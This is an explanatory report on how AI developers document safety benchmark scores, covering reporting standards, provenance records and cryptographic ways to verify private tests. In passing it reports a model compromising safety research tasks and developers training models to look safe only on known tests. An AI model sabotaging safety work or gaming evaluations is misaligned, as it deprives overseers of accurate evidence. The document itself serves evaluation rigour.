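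The rate also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. A language model sorted the benchmarks into 18 categories using only their names. Human reviewers then checked its choices and added the safety label to Cybench and CyberGym, which measure hacking ability. Many of the other categories cover abilities such as mathematics, law and software engineering, and the collection leans towards capability tests in English.

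The study has no separate figures for missing settings or disagreement on safety benchmarks, so the 96.5% and 51.9% may be much too high or too low for those benchmarks.

### Closer readings of the documents

A person reading a card can find a setting that a converter misses. Three groups have published close readings besides Campsie and colleagues, who collected cards for their blog Free Systems. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed one Anthropic card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on what they disclose about their main models. In a 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, described companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

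| Review | Sample | Scoring rule | What it covers about a test's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campsie and colleagues | 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words | None for disclosure; they condensed the cards into trading cards | Differences in versions, subsets, tools and settings |
| Simula | One Anthropic card, compared with four earlier ones and with OpenAI and Google cards | Written judgements | Whether outsiders could reproduce the main results |
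| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, one main model each | 100 indicators worth one point each | Code and prompts for repeating tests; overlap with training data |
| Future of Life Institute | Eight companies, one model each, four areas of risk | Written descriptions, no score | Names of tests, set-up, baselines and metrics, with some item counts |

The Transparency Index scores publishing a result separately from making it repeatable. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's scoring sheet for Claude 4, gives Anthropic a point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results. It gives no point for publishing the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat those evaluations. Anthropic had replied that some of its tests were public, and that it kept others private because they contained dangerous information or to keep them out of training data.

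Using a public benchmark was not enough to earn the equivalent point for tests of ability. Anthropic answered that anyone could find its standard benchmarks online. The scorers noted that Anthropic had added text to the prompt for one of them, Tau-bench, and had not released its exact code and prompts. The same applied to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with public problems but no standard way of testing a model on them.

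This rule requires the published material to let outsiders reproduce all of a developer's risk results. A company that releases nine of its ten tests gets zero, the same as one that releases none. A company that keeps dangerous items private but publishes their number, a hash and the grading rules also gets zero. The index therefore doesn't distinguish a carefully identified private test from one the company barely describes.

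Companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. But only three of the 100 indicators cover the code and prompts needed to repeat an evaluation. A company could score 97 without making any test repeatable, so the total is a weak measure of how precisely companies identify their tests. More relevant here, companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and none of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

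Wan and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024, which they treat as a decline in transparency. But they had changed many of the indicators and some of the companies, so part of the fall could come from harder questions. Many safety scores are difficult to compare for the same reason. Some companies did become less open, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

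The Future of Life Institute's indicator is more useful for learning which tests a company ran. It covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. The institute found tests in all four areas for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found no mention of automated AI research tests from the other five companies, and no mention of cybersecurity tests from three of those five, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

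Some of its entries show how much of a test a company ran. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Google ran five tests from RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, and left out two because of security concerns about internet access. Other entries give only a label, such as "LAB-Bench subset" for Anthropic's biology test. The indicator also records whether each company ran its final safety tests on the version it released, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai as having done so. The institute's listed "methodological details" don't include any item lists or grading rubrics.

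Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because the scores depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Anthropic could publish its software and methods, but that wouldn't give outsiders the computing budget or the missing API settings. At the time of the review, outsiders couldn't have rerun the tests anyway, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide after a US export control directive.

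Simula found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about comparisons with competitors and contaminated test items, but criticized it for omitting some details about contamination that earlier cards had included. Simula lists the full review as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

Campsie and colleagues set out to compare models. They found that cards often covered different tests, and that when two cards included the same benchmark, the version, the subset of tasks, the scaffold or the reasoning effort could differ. They don't count how often this happened. Their set of trading cards, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models, 16 of them from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a count based on it would mostly describe those two companies.

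All of these reviews depend on finding the relevant document. *AI Transparency Atlas*, a 2025 project that scores model documentation under 23 headings, including jailbreak tests, gathers its evidence through automated web searches. Wan and colleagues tried AI agents for the same purpose and found them helpful, but still reviewed everything the agents retrieved by hand. If a search misses a technical appendix, details that the company published appear to be missing, just as they do when a converter misses a footnote.

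### Why a long card can leave a score untraceable

The collected system cards average about 30,700 words, but companies use most of the extra length to report more tests, compare more models and describe interesting behaviour, which doesn't help a reader trace a particular score. The GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, yet OpenAI doesn't say in it how many prompts its static jailbreak set contains.

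The missing details are usually short. A common type of hash has 64 characters, and an item count is a single number. If identifying the items, prompt, model, settings and grader took 50 words per score, a card with 100 scores would need 5,000 words, or fewer if several scores came from the same test. A company could also put these details in a separate file. Shorter cards sometimes do better on a particular detail. Campsie and colleagues consider the Grok 4.6 card to be xAI's first extensive one, but xAI had already printed its full honesty instruction in the earlier Grok 4 Fast card.

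The details of a test can also be spread across several documents, as Anthropic's harmful-request test is across a chain of earlier cards. For Google's tests of scheming, the Future of Life Institute found the methods in a separate research paper rather than the model card. A reader who finds all the documents still has to work out whether the company used the same version of the test each time.

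Published results can be hard to notice in a long card. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in its card, but Simula argues that it did so without drawing attention to it, beneath a reassuring headline. Campsie and colleagues note that Mowshowitz's analyses of individual cards are often book-length because reconstructing the evidence and its caveats takes so much work.

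A company can also identify each component of its tests for most of its scores and still leave most of those scores impossible to repeat exactly. The first table of disclosure levels, for Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate, had eight components, and an outsider needs all eight to repeat a test exactly. If a company identifies each component exactly for 90% of its scores, and the omissions are independent, only about 43% of its scores would have all eight identified (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). At 80% per component, the share would be about 17%.

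## Reporting standards and provenance records

A developer could supply many of the details missing from release documents by filling in a form, and researchers have proposed several. Some are guidelines for report writers that list what a reader needs to know about a test. Others are file formats that fix the name and type of each entry so that software can check a record and compare it with others. A person has to judge whether a test's purpose is adequately explained, but software is much better at detecting a change to one of 400 test items.

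### Guidance for people who write reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they ran the model, the model's score, human scores on the same test, and the developer's conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, so a test with a language-model grader and no human comparison has to meet only 22.

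Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. For test items, a report earns credit by stating how many the model attempted. If those were only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the testers chose the items. Anthropic's statement that it ran 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints would probably earn the full point. OpenAI's "subset of the most difficult problems" from ExploitGym, with no count, would earn nothing. (Both are cybersecurity tests, which the first version of STREAM doesn't cover, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.)

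Under STREAM, if a language model grades the responses, the report must identify that model and any changes to it, describe the grading procedure, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. The phrase "LLM-based grading models" in the GPT-5 card would not meet this requirement. STREAM also calls for the exact version of the tested model, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

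A developer gets credit for these details only if they are in the report itself, not in an earlier card or the benchmark's paper. Anthropic would therefore lose points for describing its harmful-request test partly by reference to previous cards.

McCaslin and colleagues tried STREAM's scoring on several existing reports to find unclear wording. Five people used a near-final draft to score two recent reports, and the team revised the criteria after their feedback. The scorecard shown in the paper is a stylized example that doesn't grade a real company. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test, and a high score wouldn't show that a model was safe.

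*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and introduces a shorter summary for general-purpose models. The summary lists the languages and media tested, each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method, and any outside risk assessment. Safety results go in a separate table.

Cards filled in for real models show which details a reader can recover. The card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model, lists one safety result, 80.6 on "Tülu 3 Safety", without a metric. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists no safety results, and no metric for 6 of its 11 ability scores. A reader can see these gaps at a glance, which is harder in a 30,000-word card. But every gap is marked "N.A.", so the reader can't tell whether a test wasn't run or a detail wasn't published.

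A third proposal, *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), documents the test separately from any model's score. Its 27 questions for test builders cover who made the test, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. The researchers completed factsheets for well-known tests including ImageNet and HumanEval. A builder could fill in the factsheet once, and every developer who used the test could then refer to it.

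| | STREAM | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Number attempted, with one example item and answer | Benchmark name, languages and media | Data sources, size, and whether the data changes over time |
| Prompts | Techniques used to get the best performance from the model | Whether the prompt included worked examples, with the prompt available | How the test operates and what access to the model it needs |
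| Graders | Identity, procedure and comparison with other graders | Metric | Type of judge, such as an expert, a program or a language model |
| Exclusions | Length of the full test and how the testers chose a subset | No separate entry | Splits of the data and risks of contamination |

Neither STREAM nor EvalCards requires a list of items or a hash, so a developer could follow both and still leave its test items at the "described" level. Eval Factsheets uses broad size bands and counts everything under 1,000 samples as small, so the band alone wouldn't distinguish the 313 requests in StrongREJECT from a 50-item subset of AdvBench.

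In its November 2026 guide to safety evaluations, Anthropic treats reporting as a separate stage, after designing and running the test. The company explains that by "safer than its predecessor" it means that a model scored better on tests that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. It also separates requests for harmful material from innocent requests that could lead to accidental harm, such as a question about a drug dose. A report should state which kind of request each test item is, because refusing may be the right response to a request for a weapon but not to a worried patient.

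### A format that software can check

Every Eval Ever, the common format that Batzner and colleagues proposed, stores each test run as a structured file. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues are a display built partly on these files. Each record has up to five blocks:

| Block | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it comes from a test run or a published document |
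| Model | The model's identifier and the service or local software that ran it |
| Configuration | Temperature, token limit and other settings |
| Results | Each score with its metric, its range, whether lower is better, and any margin of error |
| Individual items | An optional separate file with the prompt, response and verdict for each item |

If a tester doesn't know a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of giving a default value that someone rerunning the test might copy.

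A record needs only an identifier, a creation time, a source, the name of the test software, a model and at least one result. It can pass the automatic checks without a temperature or any individual test items. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements minimal because a stricter format would exclude most existing results.

The format gives each run a random identifier and does not specify any set of fields as enough to define a test. Another option was to build the identifier from a fixed set of fields, such as the model, benchmark, software and temperature, and treat runs with matching fields as repeats of the same test.

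One of their own experiments shows why this was sensible. They reran Entity-Matching, a test in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product, and compared their run with the official results from HELM, Stanford's testing project. Both runs used the same recipe, input files and random seed, and each had 1,000 items numbered in the same way, but they had no items in common. An update to pandas, a widely used data-handling library, had changed the order of the rows before the software drew its sample, so the same seed produced a different sample.

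An identifier built from the benchmark, recipe and seed would have been the same for these two tests. Batzner and colleagues noticed the difference because they matched items by a hash of each prompt and its correct answer. The drawback of random identifiers is that someone else has to work out later which records are duplicates.

Once the repository accepts a record, nobody may change its results. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records point to each other. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. If people disagree about whether a run was fair, the maintainers can mark the record as disputed, but they don't decide who is right. These procedures were untested when Batzner and colleagues described them, because no dispute had arisen.

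Under these rules, OpenAI's correction to GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores would have left both the old and the new figures available.

### What test software already logs

Nobody has to type most of these details, because the programs that run tests save them. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for HELM and for two widely used programs, Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI. The converters draw on the following entries:

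| | Inspect | Language Model Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset details, including its location | Dataset path and split for each task |
| Prompts | Template, plus the messages for each item | Prompt for each item, if the tester saves them |
| Software | Versions of the installed packages | Version of the harness |
| Settings | Generation settings, tools, limits and retries | Generation settings and number of worked examples |
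| Grading | Grading model and its instructions, if the scoring code makes them available | Metric, and the filter applied to the answers |
| Individual items | Messages, scores, errors and the reason each response stopped | Response, score and three hashes, if the tester saves them |

The harness hashes the question, the full prompt and the target answer separately. If only the prompt hash differs between two runs, the tester changed the text around the question but not the question itself.

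Some of these entries narrow down a component without identifying it. A dataset path identifies the data only if the saved revision is recorded with it. A program's version number doesn't identify its code if the tester has edited that code, so the record also needs a code revision.

Logs can also show that something went wrong without showing why. When Batzner and colleagues reran a reasoning test on the open model Pythia-6.9B, they found that the official responses were all empty and scored zero, while their own run produced text and scored above zero. The official run had used an outside service whose responses began with a line break. The test's settings treated a line break as the signal to stop, so the software discarded everything after it. The record in the common format showed the empty responses, but the researchers needed HELM's more detailed files and its source code to find the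 cause. On a refusal test, a careless grader could have counted those empty responses as refusals and given the model a perfect score.

A tool designed for safety tests can store more of what matters to them. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, introduced SimpleAudit for organizations that need to compare models in a language or sector with no suitable benchmark. One model, the auditor, plays the user in a conversation of limited length. A second model, the judge, rates the tested model's conduct from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. For N scenarios with ratings s, the score is

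**score = 100/(4N) × Σ s**

Each run's record includes the scenarios, rubric, conversation limit, settings, model identifiers, transcripts and verdicts. The scenarios come in numbered packs. Gautam and colleagues treat a change to any of these components, including the auditor or the judge, as a new test whose scores can't be compared directly with the old one's.

Their results justify such a strict rule. They compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5, the reference judge. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave "low" or "pass" ratings to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high in severity. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time when it judged the same transcripts again. All the judges they compared with GPT-5 belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so a record that named the judge only as "Qwen3.5" could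 refer to one with either the 44% rate or the 10% rate.

The choice of auditor matters at least as much as the choice of judge. A judge that is harsh to every model lowers all their scores, but much of that effect disappears when a tester subtracts one score from another. A stronger auditor can also change the differences between scores. When GPT-5 played the user, the scores of all the safety-trained models fell into a narrow range, which made the models hard to tell apart.

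The provenance record should also include the formula used to combine ratings into a safety score. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri rates conversations on 38 scales by default and lets users choose which to combine and how, so two people with the same transcripts and ratings could publish different safety scores. Gautam and colleagues found that Petri could produce reliable comparisons, but only after the user had committed to particular scales and a way of combining them.

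### A complete record for one score

Suppose a company called Northlake reports that its model Heron 2 refused 93.0% of harmful requests. The table below gives a complete record for that score. Short placeholders replace the full-length hashes. The last column compares the record with version 0.2.2 of the Every Eval Ever format, using the fields that Batzner and colleagues list.

| Field | Entry | Does the format cover it? |
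|---|---|---|
| Record | Identifier 8f2c | Yes, required |
| Tester and date | Northlake, the developer; May 4, 2026 | Tester required; date of the run optional |
| Model | Heron 2, April 28 snapshot; weights hash b31a | Identifier required; hash needs adding |
| Test items | Request file, version 3.1; 412 requests; hash 7c1e | Source required; file version and hash need adding |
| Exclusions | 12 duplicates, removed before the run, with a list | Identifiers of items used, yes; exclusions and reasons need adding |
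| Prompt template | The request alone, with no system prompt | Yes, as an extra detail |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; high reasoning effort; 4,000-token limit; one response per request | Yes, optional |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters off | Needs adding |
| Test software | Version 2.4; code revision 91d0 | Name and version, yes; revision needs adding |
| Responses | 400 responses, none empty; hash a41d | Optional file; separate hash needs adding |
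| Grader | The model Warden 1, April 10 snapshot; grading prompt hash 66f8 | Model and prompt, yes; prompt hash needs adding |
| Rubric | Version 2; a response passes if it gives no usable help | Text, as part of the grading prompt; version needs adding |
| Verdicts | 372 passes and 28 failures; hash e09b | Yes, in the optional file |
| Calculation | 372/400 = 93.0%, with a margin of ±2.5 points from the simple formula | Score and margin, yes; choice of formula as an extra detail |

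Northlake could put everything marked "needs adding" in the format's sections for additional details. But another company might call the same entry "filters" or "mitigations", and software couldn't match the two. Giving the entry a standard field name in the format would solve this.

In June, Northlake switches to a newer snapshot of Warden 1 and uses it to regrade the 400 stored responses, without running Heron 2 again. Twelve responses change from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, leaving 362 passes, or 90.5%.

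| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | 8f2c | c57b |
| Test items | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Responses | a41d | a41d |
| Grader | Warden 1, April 10 | Warden 1, June 2 |
| Grading prompt | 66f8 | 66f8 |
| Verdicts | e09b | 19d3 |
| Score | 93.0% | 90.5% |

The response hashes match, so both grader snapshots judged exactly the same text, and the difference in scores does not mean that Heron 2 had become less safe. A reader who saw only the two scores, in cards published a few months apart, might think it had. Someone with access to the files could also read the 14 responses on which the snapshots disagreed and decide which was right.

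The records would be useful even if Northlake had called both graders "Warden 1" and left out the dates. Identical responses with different verdicts would still show that the change came from the grading. The cause could be a new snapshot or randomness in the grader's output. Northlake could check which by grading the responses again with the old snapshot, if it was still available.

The second record also serves as a baseline for Northlake's next model, and Northlake got it without running Heron 2 again.

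The separate hash for responses shows whether the responses themselves changed. Every Eval Ever stores responses and verdicts in one file with one hash, so a new grader changes the hash even if every response is the same. Anyone with both versions of the file can compare the responses line by line, but if the company keeps them private, an outsider can tell only that something changed.

### Costs and weaknesses

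These records add work for safety teams already on tight release schedules. Of the 22 STREAM criteria that apply to an automatically graded test with no human comparison, five concern overall conclusions and need to be answered only once per report. If each of the other 17 took two 20-word sentences, one test would take 680 words. Ten tests would take 6,800 words, more than a fifth of the length of an average system card.

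McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM covers work a careful tester has already done, and that many criteria can be met in a few sentences. They provide a three-page template, suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, and hope that a checklist will save time. Dhar and colleagues say that a reporting standard shouldn't require tests that need excessive computing power, and suggest that software could draft the entries from technical documents for the authors to check. For file formats, most of the work is writing a converter, after which each record takes very little effort.

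Rerunning tests because nobody kept the results is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in their collection with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per test and exclude the extra cost of agents, so the real figure could be much higher.

Adoption is a harder problem. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field had an entry, giving equal weight to each of the 31 source formats in their collection. The model's name was always present, but temperature appeared only 23% of the time and the service that ran the model 27%. When every result was weighted equally instead, the service was missing or unknown in more than 98% of cases. The two figures for the service differ partly because 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, which seldom include such settings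 in a form that software can read.

They accept incomplete records, make the gaps visible, and reward substantial contributors with co-authorship of papers. This has quickly produced a large collection, but it gives developers little reason to fill in the optional fields, because a record without them is equally valid. STREAM puts more pressure on developers because outsiders can score a published report without the developer's cooperation, and a developer may not want to score visibly lower than its rivals.

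A record can also be complete but wrong. If someone at xAI had used the plan for the Grok 4 refusal tests to fill in a form, they would have entered "multilingual" for languages, although the tests ran only in English. The automatic checks in Every Eval Ever wouldn't catch a false entry, because they cover problems such as missing fields, wrong data types and missing files. A hash wouldn't catch it either, because a file with false entries still has a valid hash.

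Selective publication is harder to notice because a company that publishes only its best run can still fill in every field of the record truthfully. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the model's typical score. STREAM's question about the number of runs addresses this problem, provided the company answers truthfully.

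The proposed standards partly address vague answers, withheld details and uncorrected errors. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, because these are harder to answer with empty phrases. If details are too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Dhar and colleagues want each report to name a team that handles challenges, with published deadlines and a commitment to correct confirmed errors.

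Gautam and colleagues rely on other people repeating the tests. Anyone who suspects that a tester chose a weak auditor to make a model look safer can run the same SimpleAudit scenarios with a stronger auditor and publish the result. This is the best protection against a dishonest record, but it works only if the scenarios are public and the critic can run the model, and neither is true for a private test of an unreleased model.

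Finally, links stop working. Dhar and colleagues list outdated links among the reasons readers struggle to find evaluation details, though their own cards rely on links for outside risk assessments and further documentation. They recommend keeping the card with the model, for example as a file in the same online repository, so that the two are less likely to get separated. STREAM avoids much of the problem by requiring the information in the report itself, which makes the report longer.

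Item files are usually too large to print, so a report has to link to them. A hash printed beside the link would let a reader confirm that a copy from an archive or another researcher matches the original file, provided that someone has kept a copy.

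## Checking a test that must stay private

A hash printed beside a link helps only readers who can get the file, and many safety tests will never be released. A developer can still give outsiders something to check. How much it should give depends on why it is keeping the test secret.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some test questions are dangerous to publish with their answers. For example, an answered set of questions about making a virus spread more easily would amount to partial instructions for doing it. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to share such a test without its answers. Experts write the questions and replace each correct answer with its hash. Anyone who already knows an answer can hash it and check that it matches, but the hash reveals little to others. The hashing method is deliberately slow so that a computer can't quickly try millions of guesses.

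Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) note in *TRUCE* that companies build internal tests from user data and withhold them from researchers for privacy reasons.

Test items can also leak into training data by accident. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models by testing the models through services that could use conversations for training. A test kept off the internet can therefore still leak if the tester sends it to the model's developer.

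A developer that knows the questions can also optimize for them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train its model to behave safely only on particular test tasks. This risk is a good reason for an outside evaluator to hide its questions from developers, but a weaker reason for a developer to hide its own test from the public, since the developer already knows the questions.

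| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Hazardous items, answers and responses, and any part of the rubric that contains them | Topics and a harmless example |
| Users' privacy | Conversations and identifying details | Languages, dates and the sampling method |
| Leakage into training data | Items, close paraphrases and answers | The general rubric and retired items |
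| Optimization | Items, attack methods and perhaps the grading prompt | Categories and the general pass standard |

These reasons don't normally justify withholding the number of items, the version history or the version of the grader. A note such as "Version 3.1, 412 requests, 12 added since May" contains nothing that a model could memorize or an attacker could use. Rajore and colleagues also mention a commercial motive, since a good internal test helps a company build better models than its rivals. That might explain why a company leaves out more details, but it has nothing to do with safety.

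### Committing to a file before the test

Northlake, the invented company with 412 private requests, could fix its test file in advance by publishing a hash commitment. It would take four steps:

1. **Put the file in a standard form.** Northlake fixes the order of the requests, the text encoding and the line endings. A single invisible character changes the hash, so two honest copies could otherwise fail to match.
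2. **Add a secret.** It generates a long random value, called a salt, and joins it to the file.
3. **Publish the hash.** Before running the test, it calculates the hash of the salt and file together and publishes the result with the date.
4. **Open the commitment.** Later, it gives an auditor the file and the salt. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the hashes.

With SHA-256, a standard hashing method, the published value is

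**commitment = SHA-256(salt + file)**, where + means joining the two.

If the hashes match, the auditor has the file that Northlake committed to. Northlake can't swap in a more flattering file, because there is no practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

The salt stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents. Without it, anyone who suspected that Northlake had copied a public benchmark could hash that benchmark and compare. Guessing is easiest when a developer publishes a separate hash for each item. Suppose Northlake had picked 50 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench. There are roughly 10⁷⁰ possible selections, far too many to try against a single hash of the whole set. But if Northlake published an unsalted hash of each prompt, anyone could identify all 50 by hashing the 520 candidates. A secret random salt for each item prevents this.

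Northlake should keep the same salt as long as the file stays the same. If it used a new salt for each system card, the hash would change even when the requests hadn't, and readers couldn't tell that two scores came from the same requests.

Commitments can also cover grading. In Pardasani and Singh (2026), *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, a language model grades an answer and publishes a salted hash of its score before being told which model wrote the answer, so it can't later adjust the score to suit that model. In a pilot with 58 questions, some graders gave different scores once they were told which model wrote the answer, but the pilot compared so many pairs of models that a few differences would be expected by chance.

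### Revealing some of the items

An auditor needs the whole file to check a single hash. A tree of hashes, also called a Merkle tree, lets a developer reveal selected items and keep the rest secret. For a test with four items, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each item with its own salt, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
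3. It hashes ab and cd together to get the root, and publishes only the root.

To reveal item C, the developer hands over C, its salt, and the hashes d and ab. The reader hashes C with its salt to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines cd with ab to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the reader has confirmed that C was in the original set without seeing A, B or D.

The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the size of the test, at about log₂ n for n items (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026). Northlake's 412 requests would need nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

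A developer that chooses which items to reveal will naturally choose favorable ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that removes that choice. The data holder first registers a commitment with several independent servers. A public network issues a new random value every three seconds, and a value issued just after registration determines which items the holder must reveal. Any selected item that the holder doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

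A random sample is better at finding widespread faults than rare ones. If an auditor sees 10% of 1,000 items, there is less than a 1% chance that the sample misses all of 50 bad items, but a 35% chance that it misses all of 10. A cheating company could raise its chance of hiding ten bad items to 88% by registering five commitments to the same data and showing only the most favorable sample. NoCherry counters this by having the parties agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and honest servers accept only one commitment per name.

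NoCherry took 200 milliseconds on a laptop to commit to 100,000 items. It publishes a hash for every item instead of the root of a tree, so the hashes for a set that size take up about 6.7 megabytes. Karamuk and colleagues list a tree version as future work and have not yet deployed the current version in production.

The larger drawback is that revealed items are no longer private. If a developer reveals a random tenth of its remaining private items at each release and doesn't replace them, less than half of the original set is still private after seven releases.

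### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but the test in it may still be bad. For example, a hash of MSSBench would have matched despite the test's telltale image sizes.

The hash also doesn't prove that the developer used the file in the reported run. Northlake could hash one set of requests and test Heron 2 on another, on purpose or through a settings error like the one that limited xAI's refusal tests to English.

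Nor does it reveal discarded runs. And if Northlake published the hash only after seeing the results, it could have removed awkward items first.

Stored responses and logs help with some of this, but the developer produces those too. The two methods below link the file, the model and the result, and rely less on trusting the developer.

### Running the test in attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area called an enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. It also signs a hash of the software running inside, using a key tied to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending anything to the enclave, provided they know which software the hash stands for.

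*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests like this. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test items and code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, items and code. The statement goes into a public log. A customer could later ask for an attestation that the model answering their questions has the same hash as the tested one, which would show whether a product still contains the snapshot described in its system card.

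Their prototype was slow. It ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs large models, so the team compressed the model and ran it on ordinary processors. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

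Schnabl and colleagues report that running the model in the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. Their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches their run on ordinary processors without an enclave. The model also scored lower on the MMLU exam in the enclave (51.4%) than on the GPU (58.9%). An attested score for a compressed model may therefore not hold for the full model that customers use.

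GPUs with a secure mode avoid most of this slowdown. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on Nvidia's H100 and measured 0.0535 seconds per item in secure mode and 0.0530 in normal mode, a difference of about 1%.

Human work then takes most of the time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. In place of secret material, the trial used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the calculation.

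*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which both the model's weights and the prompts were secret. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One set of prompts, which no model had processed before, came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, ran these prompts and judged the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

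The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the evaluators still had to take some things on trust. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, because each build includes private signing keys. The arrangement gives evaluators strong protection against a rogue cloud technician, but less against Google itself.

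The report also doesn't state how many prompts were run or what the model scored. It labels the AILuminate prompts version 1.0 and the hazard definitions version 1.4 without explaining the difference. Because AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves, the attestation can't cover those judgments.

Attestation doesn't rule out discarded runs either. A public log of results makes discarded runs harder to hide, but whoever hosts the enclave can shut it down, perhaps before it outputs a bad result.

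Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, can now run models on patient data in secure hardware without exposing the data or the models' code.

### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use a kind of proof that is short, quick to check and reveals nothing about the secret numbers behind it. The developer proceeds as follows:

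1. It publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. It translates the model's calculation into a long list of arithmetic conditions.
3. It runs the model on each test item in the usual way.
4. For each output, it produces a proof that weights with the published hash turn this input into this output.
5. It bundles the proofs, or combines them into one further proof of the overall score.

Anyone can then check the result without seeing the weights. The basic design uses public test items, but a developer could hide them and publish only the hash of the dataset. South and colleagues point out that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself. It becomes useful when two models' scores share a dataset hash, because readers then know that both were tested on the same items.

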